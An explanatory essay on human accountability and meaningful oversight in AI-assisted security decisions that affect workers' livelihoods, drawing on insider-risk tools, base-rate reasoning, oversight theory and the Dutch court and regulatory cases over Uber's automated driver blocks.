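# Human accountability for AI-assisted security decisions that affect people's livelihoods

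## What is an AI-assisted security decision, and who is accountable for it?

An AI-assisted security decision is a decision about a person that begins when software marks that person, or something they did, as suspicious. This mark is a *flag*, which the system usually raises because a score has passed a threshold. Most security alarms concern problems with machines, such as a virus, a strange connection or a server sending data abroad. Some concern people, and those can end in a *livelihood decision*, which takes away or restricts someone's work or income. Examples include dismissals, suspensions, blocked work accounts and refused security clearances.

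Employers run such software over their staff's logins, messages and file transfers to find data leaks. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms use it to look for fraud by drivers and couriers. Platforms also compare workers' selfies with stored photographs. The BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that Uber Eats told the courier Pa Edrissa Manjang in 2021 that it would remove his account over "continued mismatches", and that he later received a payout. Shops search till records and camera footage for theft by customers and cashiers. In the United States, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) monitors people who hold security clearances. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases, and staff assess each alert before anyone rules on the clearance.

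### From a download to a dismissal

In an invented case, a firm of 10,000 people uses an insider-risk tool, software that looks for staff who might steal or leak data. At 1:40 one morning, a worker named Ines downloads 4,000 files from a project archive. She normally downloads fewer than 400 a day. Her manager had phoned the previous evening to ask her to save a copy before the archive moved to a new server, but the tool has no record of the call.

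An AI-assisted security decision starts with data. Microsoft, for example, sells a tool called Purview Insider Risk Management, which draws on logs from Microsoft's office software and can also take in personnel records. A poor performance review or a demotion can then bring a worker under closer watch, although Microsoft says that most people don't respond maliciously to such events.

The tool turns the data into a score. According to Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities*, the score depends on the type of activity, its amount and frequency, the user's history of risky activity, and other factors that make the activity look more serious. The score determines whether an alert counts as low, medium or high severity. The customer cannot change how the score determines severity, but can change the threshold at which activity produces an alert. According to Texas A&M University's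 *Insider Risk Management*, a user there who suddenly downloads ten times their normal volume triggers an investigation, as Ines would have.

After the tool raises a flag, a second AI system may handle it before any person does. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* describes an agent that sorts alerts into "needs attention", "less urgent" and "not categorized", following the security team's plain-language instructions. An AI assistant can then summarise the case for the analyst.

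Peter, a security analyst, then reviews the flag and can dismiss it as harmless or confirm it and open a case. Microsoft lets an analyst dismiss up to 400 alerts at once, which helps against overload but suggests how little attention one flag may get. The tool hides names behind pseudonyms by default. That protects Ines from gossip and prejudice, but it also means Peter can't ring her manager until someone reveals who she is. He needs to ring somebody, because Microsoft says that investigators, personnel staff or managers have to work out whether unusual behaviour is malicious or merely outside a person's normal workflow.

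The firm then chooses a measure. It might send Ines a reminder of the rules, or suspend or dismiss her. It might also freeze her login for the night, which is a *containment measure*, a quick, reversible step taken before the facts are settled. The line between these measures can blur, because a person under a temporary restriction that nobody resolves starts to lose work. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports a complaint from the US contractor MANTECH that unresolved vetting alerts had kept some employees out of new positions or programmes. On that account, an open alert was enough to keep them out without anyone ruling against them. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (Performance Accountability Council, 2026) shows that the number of vetting alerts awaiting resolution rose from 9,000 to 27,000 within one quarter.

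Last, there may be an appeal, in which Ines tells someone about the phone call and that person can reverse the decision. Microsoft's workflow starts with policy and ends with action, so an appeal exists only if the employer, a contract or the law provides one.

### Provider, deployer and operator

Several organisations and people have contributed to the decision by the time Ines hears of it. The European Union's AI Act defines two of their roles. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority, for anything other than private purposes. Here the software company is the provider and Ines's employer is the deployer. A firm that builds a tool for its own use is both. Organisations can also change roles. *Subject Roles in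 the EU AI Act* (2025) describes how Article 25 ties accountability to control. For example, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

Peter is the *operator*, the person at the deployer who handles the flag and decides or recommends what to do. He is also a *reviewer* while he is checking a flag. The Act uses "operator" differently, as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain.

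### How often a flag is right

Suppose that ten of the 10,000 staff steal data in a given year, and that the tool catches 90% of thieves but also flags 1% of innocent people (its *false flag rate*). All these figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal data | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

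Nine of about 109 flags are right, or roughly 8%. In general, if *b* is the share of thieves in the workforce (the base rate), *d* the share of thieves that the tool catches and *f* the false flag rate, then

share of flags that are right = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

The result is low because innocent people outnumber thieves 999 to one, and a small percentage of a very large group is still a lot of people. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

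A flag therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove theft. It raises the chance that Ines is a thief from 0.1% to about 8%, and a firm of this size can properly investigate 109 flags a year, or about two a week. But if the firm fired everyone the tool flagged, it would fire about 100 innocent people a year along with nine thieves.

If the tool caught all ten thieves, the share of correct flags would rise only to 9%, while cutting the false flag rate to 0.1% would raise it to almost half. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes the same point about alarms for computer break-ins. Its example is a small installation with a million log records and two attacks a day. For two thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a detector that missed nothing could raise a false alarm on only about one in 100,000 harmless records.

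Someone also has to choose the threshold, which determines how many innocent people the tool will flag. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, considers a hypothetical lie-detector test of 10,000 laboratory employees, ten of them spies. With a threshold that catches eight of the spies, 1,606 people fail, of whom 1,598 are innocent. With a much stricter threshold, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The stricter test is correct for about 99.5% of the people who take it, but that figure is nearly worthless as a description of the test. Ines's employer could likewise call its tool 99% accurate even though about 92% of its flags were for innocent people. The National Research Council held that science can inform the choice of policy, but that the choice itself rests on value judgements, including how much weight to give to false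 accusations.

A failed test is more likely to indicate guilt when other evidence already points to the person. If half of the 10,000 people who take the hypothetical test are guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, 4,800 fail at the looser threshold, and 4,000 of those are guilty. A flag on someone the firm already suspects on independent grounds therefore deserves more weight than one from a sweep of the whole workforce.

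It is also hard to decide what counts as a correct flag. The National Research Council describes polygraph screening at the US Department of Energy, where 85 of the first 2,000 people tested showed a "significant response". All 85 admitted to some minor security lapse, and the examiners cleared them. Agency officials had said they were looking for serious breaches, and by that standard all 85 were false positives, yet some representatives of the programme took the admissions as evidence of high accuracy. Almost everyone with a clearance has reportedly broken some small rule, so people who passed might have confessed to as much if they had been questioned the same way. Similarly, if an investigator finds that Ines once emailed a work document to her private address, the firm may record the flag as correct even though she stole nothing.

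### What it means to be accountable

The usual definition of accountability in writing on algorithms comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever is owed the account, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

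Suppose the firm writes to Ines that its system has detected a serious violation and that its decision is final. This fails Bovens's test because the firm has informed her without justifying its decision, and it will take no questions. Now suppose the head of security has to tell an appeal panel why a download warranted a suspension. The panel asks whether anyone called the manager, finds that nobody did, reinstates Ines and reprimands the person who suspended her. This case has all of Bovens's elements. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, also makes explicit the standards that the forum, here the appeal panel, uses to judge. The panel needs to know beforehand what checks the firm expects before a suspension.

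Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because an ombudsman, who often cannot punish anyone, may still secure redress, and because a different body may act on the forum's findings.

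That last point affects whether Ines can be a forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) suggests that she can, because a person harmed by someone's blameworthy action is almost always entitled to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) instead treats the public as a third party alongside the actor and the forum, and examines the barriers people face when they demand changes to a harmful system. On either view, Ines can question her employer but has little power to penalize it for a bad answer. An explanation addressed to her counts as accountability in Bovens's sense only if someone with that power, such as an appeal panel or a court, backs her questions.

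Accountability is easy to confuse with several related ideas. *Responsibility*, as *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) uses the word, covers obligations that someone defines in advance. Peter's job description may make him responsible for checking flags within a day, even if nobody ever asks him to justify a result. *Legal liability* is exposure to a penalty or a claim for compensation. It is one of the consequences that can follow an account, but a firm can also pay a settlement without explaining anything. *Transparency* means making information available. Bovens counts it as at most a precondition for accountability, since a company can publish its tool's error rates without any particular body examining them. Records are more closely related to accountability, because a hearing may take place months after the event. According to *Accountability Capture* (2025), any record-keeping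 can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. For Ines, that means a *decision record*, a file that shows what the tool put out, what Peter saw, what he decided and why.

The provider designed the scoring, the head of security chose the threshold, Peter confirmed the flag, and perhaps a personnel manager signed the letter, so it is hard to say who the actor is. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member for the conduct of the whole, or each individual for their own contribution. If the organisation is treated as the actor, an outsider does not have to find out who did what. Ines would naturally start there, because her employer chose the tool and has power over her job. For blame, Bovens thinks judging individuals by what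 they contributed is the most morally adequate approach. The two approaches can be combined, so that the firm answers to Ines and the courts, and a named person inside the firm answers for the decision to suspend her.

That person doesn't have to be Peter. Bovens also separates accountability from control, or power over what happens, and someone can easily have to give an account of something they did not control. If the tool suspended Ines automatically and Peter could only note it, he could report what happened but not justify the suspension as his own choice.

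## What separates a human in the loop from a human who can override?

Companies often reassure people that an AI system has a "human in the loop". The phrase would describe Peter whether he spent a morning looking into Ines's download or clicked "approve" without reading anything. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare such assurances to greenwashing. They ask instead what the person can see, when that person can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect.

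### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two roles by what happens if the person does nothing. A human is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by itself but they can prevent, change or override one.

If the tool proposes suspending Ines and waits for Peter's signature, Peter is a gate, because no suspension happens without him. This is true even if he has signed the last 500 proposals and spends two seconds on each. If the tool instead announces that it will suspend Ines in an hour unless Peter objects, he is a switch, because the suspension goes ahead even if he is asleep. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role differs in kind between these two arrangements, although an established scale of automation places them on neighbouring levels, as if the machine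 had only gained a little more authority.

If Peter is in the loop, the tool can't suspend Ines's account until he approves, so she keeps it when he is ill or busy. If he can only override the tool, it suspends her automatically and she stays locked out until he steps in. Most flags in her firm are wrong, so automatic suspensions would mostly affect innocent people if nobody overrode them. The firm may still prefer them, because waiting for approval also lets a real thief keep their access.

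The same person can be in the loop for one measure and on the loop for another. If the tool freezes logins automatically and Peter can override it, he is on the loop for the freeze. If only Peter can suspend people, he is in the loop for the suspension. Asking whether a firm's security system has a human in the loop therefore makes little sense without specifying the measure.

### Before, after and in advance

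Baum and Laux also sort people on the loop by when they can act. In *synchronous* oversight, Peter can step in before a suspension takes effect, however long the wait. If the firm held all its suspensions until after a Friday review, the review would still be synchronous.

In *asynchronous* oversight, he reviews past decisions. He might read last month's suspensions, notice that the tool keeps flagging people who are moving archives, and have someone adjust it. This helps the next worker, but Ines would need a separate decision, such as an appeal, to get her account back.

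*Anticipatory* oversight means setting limits in advance, such as a rule that the tool may never suspend anyone at night. Baum and Laux count this as oversight of a running system only if someone can look at the results and revise the rule. Otherwise it is part of the design. Of the three, only synchronous oversight can change what happens to Ines this time.

People who review decisions after the event may also struggle to tell whether their reviews achieve anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked a teaching chatbot's conversations with 159 students, each commenting on at least five conversations a week. The tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered, even after the researchers redesigned their screens. Their doubt was reasonable, since the comments were used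 to update the chatbot only once. Eight tutors on one course can't show how common the problem is, but Peter would be in the same position if he wrote monthly reports that nobody acted on.

### Who counts as an overseer

Someone in a position to intervene may not be good at it. Baum and Laux reserve the term *human overseer* for a person who is "systematically prepared for" the role and can consciously monitor the system and intervene where necessary to reduce its risks substantially. They admit that it is hard to say how much reduction is substantial.

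They conclude that someone acting as an overseer is always on the loop rather than in it. A person whose approval the process needs in order to run is part of that process, and so is one of the things the overseer should watch. On this view, a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better than the token approval that might satisfy a legal ban on purely automated decisions.

One person can be both operator and overseer, but the roles conflict. Peter has to get through the queue as an operator but sometimes has to hold it up as an overseer. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a similar conflict in a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the system's ranking, which may mean inviting people who look weaker on paper. If a firm has nobody else to oversee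 the decisions, Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent should review their overall pattern, or that the system should show the operator where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

A reviewer can also lose independence more gradually. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement without the system. A judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside their own reading of the case could have done so. An intensive-care clinician who has long worked with a warning system may have come to judge which patients are in danger by the system's criteria, and would then use those criteria even when overruling it. After some years of insider-risk alerts, Peter might likewise feel that 4,000 files at 1:40 in the morning looks like theft.

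### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

A human who can override needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores whatever the reviewer does. If the personnel department suspends everyone with a score above 90 whatever Peter says, his "reject" button is a pseudo-option. An option still counts as real if using it only has drawbacks for the reviewer.

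They need *epistemic access*, or enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. Peter doesn't need to know exactly how the tool computes a score, but he does need to know that it has no record of phone calls.

A human who can override needs *self-control*, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

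Finally, they need *fitting intentions*, meaning they must want to reduce the risks. An unmotivated reviewer fails this condition, as does a racist one who uses the override to mark down applicants of colour.

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, but they caution that legal responsibility may work differently. So if Peter could not have known about the phone call, or could not have stopped the suspension, he is not morally responsible for failing to prevent it, even if his name is on the letter. People in that position seem to notice this lack of knowledge or control. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

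Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must explain themselves will often take more care. But a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful flag stand, especially if they have only a hunch to report. A firm could reduce that temptation by asking for reasons whether or not the reviewer overrides the flag.

A related idea, *meaningful human control*, comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for it. *Tracking* requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. In their example, an image classifier gave good results but tracked the wrong thing, because it told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A tool that responds to the number of files but not to a manager's request has a similar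 defect, unless someone like Peter supplies the missing reason. *Tracing* requires at least one person who both understands what the system can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Nobody meets that condition if the provider's engineers know the tool's limits but think the customer is responsible, while the head of security accepts responsibility but overrates the tool. On this account, a human can have control without approving every act, but pressing a button by reflex isn't enough. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that the relevant reasons don't always favour one course of action. Before anyone has reached the manager, for instance, there may be good reasons both to suspend Ines and to leave her alone, and the tracking condition doesn't settle which to do.

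*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), whose twenty authors include Baum and Laux, breaks these conditions into smaller parts. Its framework covers whether overseers have the right information, can notice the relevant signs in it, and interpret those signs correctly. It also covers whether they are able to act, and whether acting is feasible given the effort, cost and time. Its measure of oversight is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

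One of Gaube and colleagues' worked examples is a system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, particularly for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A warning tool shows the hiring manager when a transcript is unreliable, and the manager can then ignore the score and assess the applicant directly. The warning gives the manager a specific reason to doubt that score, which Peter does not get from a number alone. While working through the example, Gaube and colleagues also realized that two officially appointed overseers might each leave the problem to the other.

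### A practical test

These conditions can be reduced to six questions about a reviewer:

1. Authority: can they stop or change the measure without anyone else's permission?
2. Independent evidence: can they get facts that the system did not select or summarise?
3. Time: can they gather and weigh those facts while still alert enough to think?
4. Skill: do they know the work, and the system's usual mistakes, well enough to tell odd behaviour from malicious behaviour?
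5. Freedom from penalty: can they overrule the system without paying for it in money, standing or extra paperwork?
6. Effect: does their change take effect before the person suffers the harm?

A *meaningful override* is one for which all six answers are yes. Authority can't make up for missing evidence, because a reviewer who has full power to reverse a decision but lacks the facts is guessing. Each answer is still a matter of degree. Sterz and colleagues point out that different settings require different amounts of knowledge and power, and a dismissal should require more of both than a reminder about the rules.

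What reviewers do is also better evidence of whether they can override than their job description. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems and how well they intervene, instead of checking that an approval button exists. A firm might check how many flags Peter rejected last year and whether those rejections stopped the suspensions.

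The test gives different results for three versions of Ines's case, with the same firm and the same Peter.

In the "approve" button version, Peter sees a score, a summary written by an AI assistant, and two buttons. He has 200 alarms to clear in an eight-hour shift, most of them about machines, which leaves under two and a half minutes for each. He must fill in a form to reject a proposal, but not to approve one.

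In the veto version, the tool notifies Peter at 1:45 that it will suspend Ines at 2:45 unless he objects. He can search the logs, but he can't ask her manager, who is asleep. To object, he has to fill out the same form.

In the investigator version, the tool blocks Ines's access to the archive overnight and does nothing more. In the morning Peter finds out who she is, rings her manager, and asks Ines what happened. By the afternoon he decides whether to suspend her, and he has to give reasons either way.

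| | "Approve" button | One-hour veto | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter's position on the suspension | In the loop | On the loop | In the loop |
| If he does nothing | No suspension | Suspension | No suspension |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent evidence | No | Logs only | Yes |
| Time | No | Not enough to reach the manager | Yes |
| Skill | Yes, but he can't use it | Yes | Yes |
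| Freedom from penalty | No | No | Yes |
| Effect before the harm | Yes | Yes, within the hour | Yes, apart from the overnight block |

The "approve" button does well on the points that are easiest to show an auditor. Peter has the authority to decide, and nothing happens to Ines until he does. But everything he knows about her comes from the system he is supposed to be checking, so he has no basis for disagreeing with it.

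Even an hour is too short to clear Ines, because the person who knows the fact that clears her won't answer the phone until morning. At ten o'clock on a weekday morning, an hour might be enough. A firm that wants a veto to be effective should therefore base the time allowed for it on how long the evidence takes to arrive.

The investigator can fail too. The head of security might suspend people whom Peter has cleared, or the firm might judge him by how many thieves he catches. He also knows from the start that the tool has flagged Ines, which may bias his findings. Sterz and colleagues mention the option of showing people the system's output only after they have formed their own view. Peter already knows about the flag, but he could still read the logs and ring the manager before he looks at the score.

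### Is approving every decision the strongest control?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest kind, but warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when people have too much to approve. Practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treat in-the-loop control as today's default and expect to move people to an on-the-loop role as confidence in the systems grows.

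There is some evidence against them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who get so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. This was their own impression, not a count of the errors they missed. The time limit was also severe, though the time pressure on Peter's night shift isn't so different.

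This evidence shows that approving everything in a hurry works badly, not that a person whose decision the process needs can't also oversee it. The investigator is a gate, since no suspension happens without him, and he is the only one of the three who passes the test. He also seems to fit Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer as someone prepared, watchful and able to intervene. Their conclusion that overseers are always on the loop depends on the further premise that oversight is by nature external to the decision. They could reply that Peter has two roles, overseeing the tool's flag and deciding on the suspension. That is coherent, and Gaube and colleagues likewise let one person be both user and overseer. But it makes the claim mostly about how to name roles, and gives Ines's firm no reason to replace its investigator with a veto.

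The common view has a different weakness because it holds only when there are few flags to review. A firm that gets two flags a week about its own staff can assign an investigator to each. A firm that gets 200 a night can't, and if it required someone to sign off on each one, most would be signed without a real investigation.

The plan to move people onto the loop as confidence grows has its own risk. Mitchell and colleagues draw on an old observation about automation, that the more a system does, the less practised its operators are when they have to step in. If Peter investigated every flag this year and only watched for exceptions from next year, he might lose the skill to overrule the tool within five years, even if he still had the authority.

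Whether a human must decide before the tool acts or can step in afterward should therefore depend on the measure. Blocking access to an archive overnight is quick to undo, and waiting for a human could give a thief time to finish, so it makes sense to let the tool act while someone who can reverse the block watches. A suspension or dismissal does more damage when it is wrong and can usually wait a day, so someone who passes the six-question test should decide on it before it takes effect.

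## What happened when Uber's software blocked drivers for suspected fraud?

Uber drivers get work through the company's app, so a driver locked out of it earns nothing from Uber until the account reopens. Uber uses software to look for fraud and says its staff check what the software finds. Between 2021 and 2026, two Amsterdam courts and the Dutch data protection authority examined how much the staff had actually decided. The cases came to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

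The legal cases depended on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 forbids, with exceptions, decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

### Two rulings in 2021

Four drivers, three from the UK and one from Lisbon, brought the first case with the support of their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Uber had closed their accounts, alleging fraud. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), Uber accused one driver of irregular trips and another of using software to manipulate the driver app. The drivers argued that an algorithm had dismissed them, and they wanted to know how it worked.

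Uber replied that the software only produced a signal. According to a summary by the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber said that a specialised team then investigated the facts, using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two of the team's members had to agree before Uber closed an account. On 11 March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this and ruled that the decisions were not solely automated.

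The court did not look into what the two employees had done in these four cases. In Dutch civil procedure, a statement counts as proven if the other side doesn't contest it. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, point out that the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its team.

The court still ordered Uber to show two of the four drivers the data behind the accusations against them. Uber had never told them what their alleged fraud consisted of, so they couldn't check that data, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the case.

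The same court ruled in a parallel case on Ola, an Uber competitor whose system automatically docked drivers' pay for rides it classified as invalid. The court held that these penalties significantly affected drivers and that Ola had to explain the main criteria and their role in each decision. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time any European court had recognised a right to such an explanation. The court did not impose the same duty on Uber because Uber had described a human review and nobody had disputed its account.

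A month later, a different group of drivers appeared to win outright. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that the District Court ordered Uber to take back five British drivers and one Dutch driver within a week and pay them just under €99,000 in total. Uber would owe €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000. The judgment, published on 14 April 2021, described the dismissals as based solely on automated processing.

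But the court gave this judgment by default, because Uber had not appeared. Uber said it had only just learned of the case because the union's representatives had not followed the proper procedure, and that it would ask the court to set the judgment aside. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said that bailiffs had served the papers at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. Neither the March ruling nor the April one is good evidence of how Uber's reviewers worked, because Uber's account of them went unchallenged in the first case and the drivers' account went unchallenged in the second.

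Uber accused one of the six, Abdifatah Abdalla, of sharing his account after the app detected two sign-in attempts from different locations. A month later, Transport for London, which licenses the city's private hire drivers, revoked his licence, so he could not work for Uber's competitors either. On 12 April 2021, a magistrates' court ordered the agency to give it back, concluding that "no investigation has taken place" and criticising its willingness to accept Uber's evidence. Transport for London said that it always asks for the evidence behind a company's decision and reviews it. A licensing authority is well placed to check a company's accusation independently, but according to the court, Transport for London had not done so.

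### What the Court of Appeal looked for

The four drivers from the first case appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. By then the drivers disputed that anyone had meaningfully intervened, so Uber had to support its claim that someone had.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* gives Uber's account of the process. Fraud-detection software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to drivers' behaviour and signalled possible fraud. Two risk-team employees then made the final decision. Their protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków and, according to Uber, had investigated every case manually.

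On paper, this process is better than what many firms have, because two people must agree and are instructed to look for further evidence. The court nevertheless found that, for three of the four drivers, Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". It therefore treated those three decisions as solely automated and found that Uber had broken Article 22.

In its evidence, Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions about these three drivers. Nothing indicated that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

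The fourth driver attended an interview before Uber closed the account. The drivers' side did not dispute this, and the court considered it plausible that a human had really intervened. Uber's message to this driver also described the conduct in question, while its messages to the other three gave no details.

The union later summarised the ruling as a finding that the review was "nothing more than a symbolic act". Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes more cautious wording. The court held that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków employees read the files before approving the software's signals. It did not establish that they had skipped this step. The two employees may have reviewed each driver's case carefully, but Uber could not or did not prove it, and it lost for that reason.

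Talking to the driver gives the reviewer facts that the software didn't select. A driver accused of taking needless detours, for example, may know about a closed road or a passenger who changed destination. In the "approve" button version of Peter's job, he saw only what the software selected. An interview isn't always necessary, since an employee could clear a driver from trip records alone. It also doesn't prove that the reviewer had an open mind, because a company can hold one after it has already decided. But reviewers who never interview drivers have a harder time correcting the software's mistakes.

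The rule that two employees must agree is weaker evidence than it seems. If both look at the same signal and the same summary, they are likely to make the same mistake, and the second signature mainly shows that they followed the procedure. Their agreement would mean more if the second person had to collect their own evidence, or if Uber could show how often the two disagreed.

### The trade-secret defence

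The drivers had also asked for information about the automated decision-making. Uber refused, arguing that the details of its fraud detection were trade secrets. It said dishonest drivers could use them to get around the checks and competitors could copy them.

The Court of Appeal rejected this defence. According to BDK Advokati, it held that the exception Uber relied on limits the right to a copy of one's data, not the right to learn about automated decisions. Uber had also failed to argue adequately that refusing to disclose anything was necessary and proportionate to protect its secrets. Metikoš (2023) stresses this second point in a Dutch case note, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, arguing that Uber and Ola could have given partial information and kept their secrets.

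In the three linked judgments of that day, two against Uber and one against Ola, the court also required the companies to give drivers information on the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons. Uber might, for example, have to tell a driver that frequent fees for cancelled rides counted heavily and sign-in locations only a little. It would not necessarily have to disclose the exact number of cancellations that triggers a signal, which would be the most useful detail to a dishonest driver.

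The court limited the right to this information to solely automated decisions, so the driver who had been interviewed did not win it. Yet the software had raised the first suspicion in all four cases, and that driver had as much reason as the others to ask how. Metikoš objects to the limit for that reason and prefers the reading of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a real reviewer treats people better but owes them less explanation of the software.

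Not every driver who won the right to an explanation received one immediately. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that on 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not obeyed the order for two of the drivers. Penalties of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000 and would keep growing until Uber complied. The union was a party to the dispute, but it quotes the judge, who thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information about its business and revenue model.

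According to the union, Uber had sent these two drivers more information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already found close to symbolic, but left out the factors and logic that the software used. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated. A description of the reviewers can't replace an explanation of why the software flagged the drivers, especially when a court has found that the flag in effect made the decision.

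In the same ruling, the court found Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient for the time being. An automated rule had compared his completed rides with the cancelled rides for which he collected a fee, and detected too many such cancellations in a short time. This explains why the software flagged him but doesn't establish fraud, since a driver can also collect these fees honestly.

### The fine of 2026

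A separate case had started in France. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator, traces it to a 2020 complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL passed the lead to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, and cooperated in the investigation. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced on 21 August. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

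On 8 October, the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national authorities cooperate, published an official summary titled *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about this. Uber has since stopped the violations.

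The fine covers two kinds of suspicion or complaint, and Uber disputes each on different grounds. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives most of Uber's reply.

| Reason for the block | Temporary block | Permanent block |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | The authority found no human involvement. Uber says these blocks were usually brief. | The fine does not cover these. Uber says a human reviewed each one, but the Court of Appeal ruled against it for three drivers in 2023. |
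| Low customer ratings | The authority found no human involvement. | The authority found that software sometimes imposed these alone. Uber says it never automated them. |

The suspected fraud included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Honest behaviour can look the same in the data, as when a driver leaves the shortest route to avoid a traffic jam or gives up on a trip because the passenger never appears. Low ratings were not a security matter, so the permanent blocks for them are weak evidence of how Uber handled fraud.

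The Court of Appeal and the authority also dealt with different faults. In the 2023 case, Uber had involved two people but couldn't show that they had exercised any judgment. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions to impose temporary blocks, so even an excellent Kraków team would have acted too late to prevent the loss of income.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human reviews and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension. It also argued that the decision concerned few people, since only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and only blocks for low ratings. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the authority has not published a total for the automated suspensions, so it is hard to judge from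 the outside whether the fine was proportionate.

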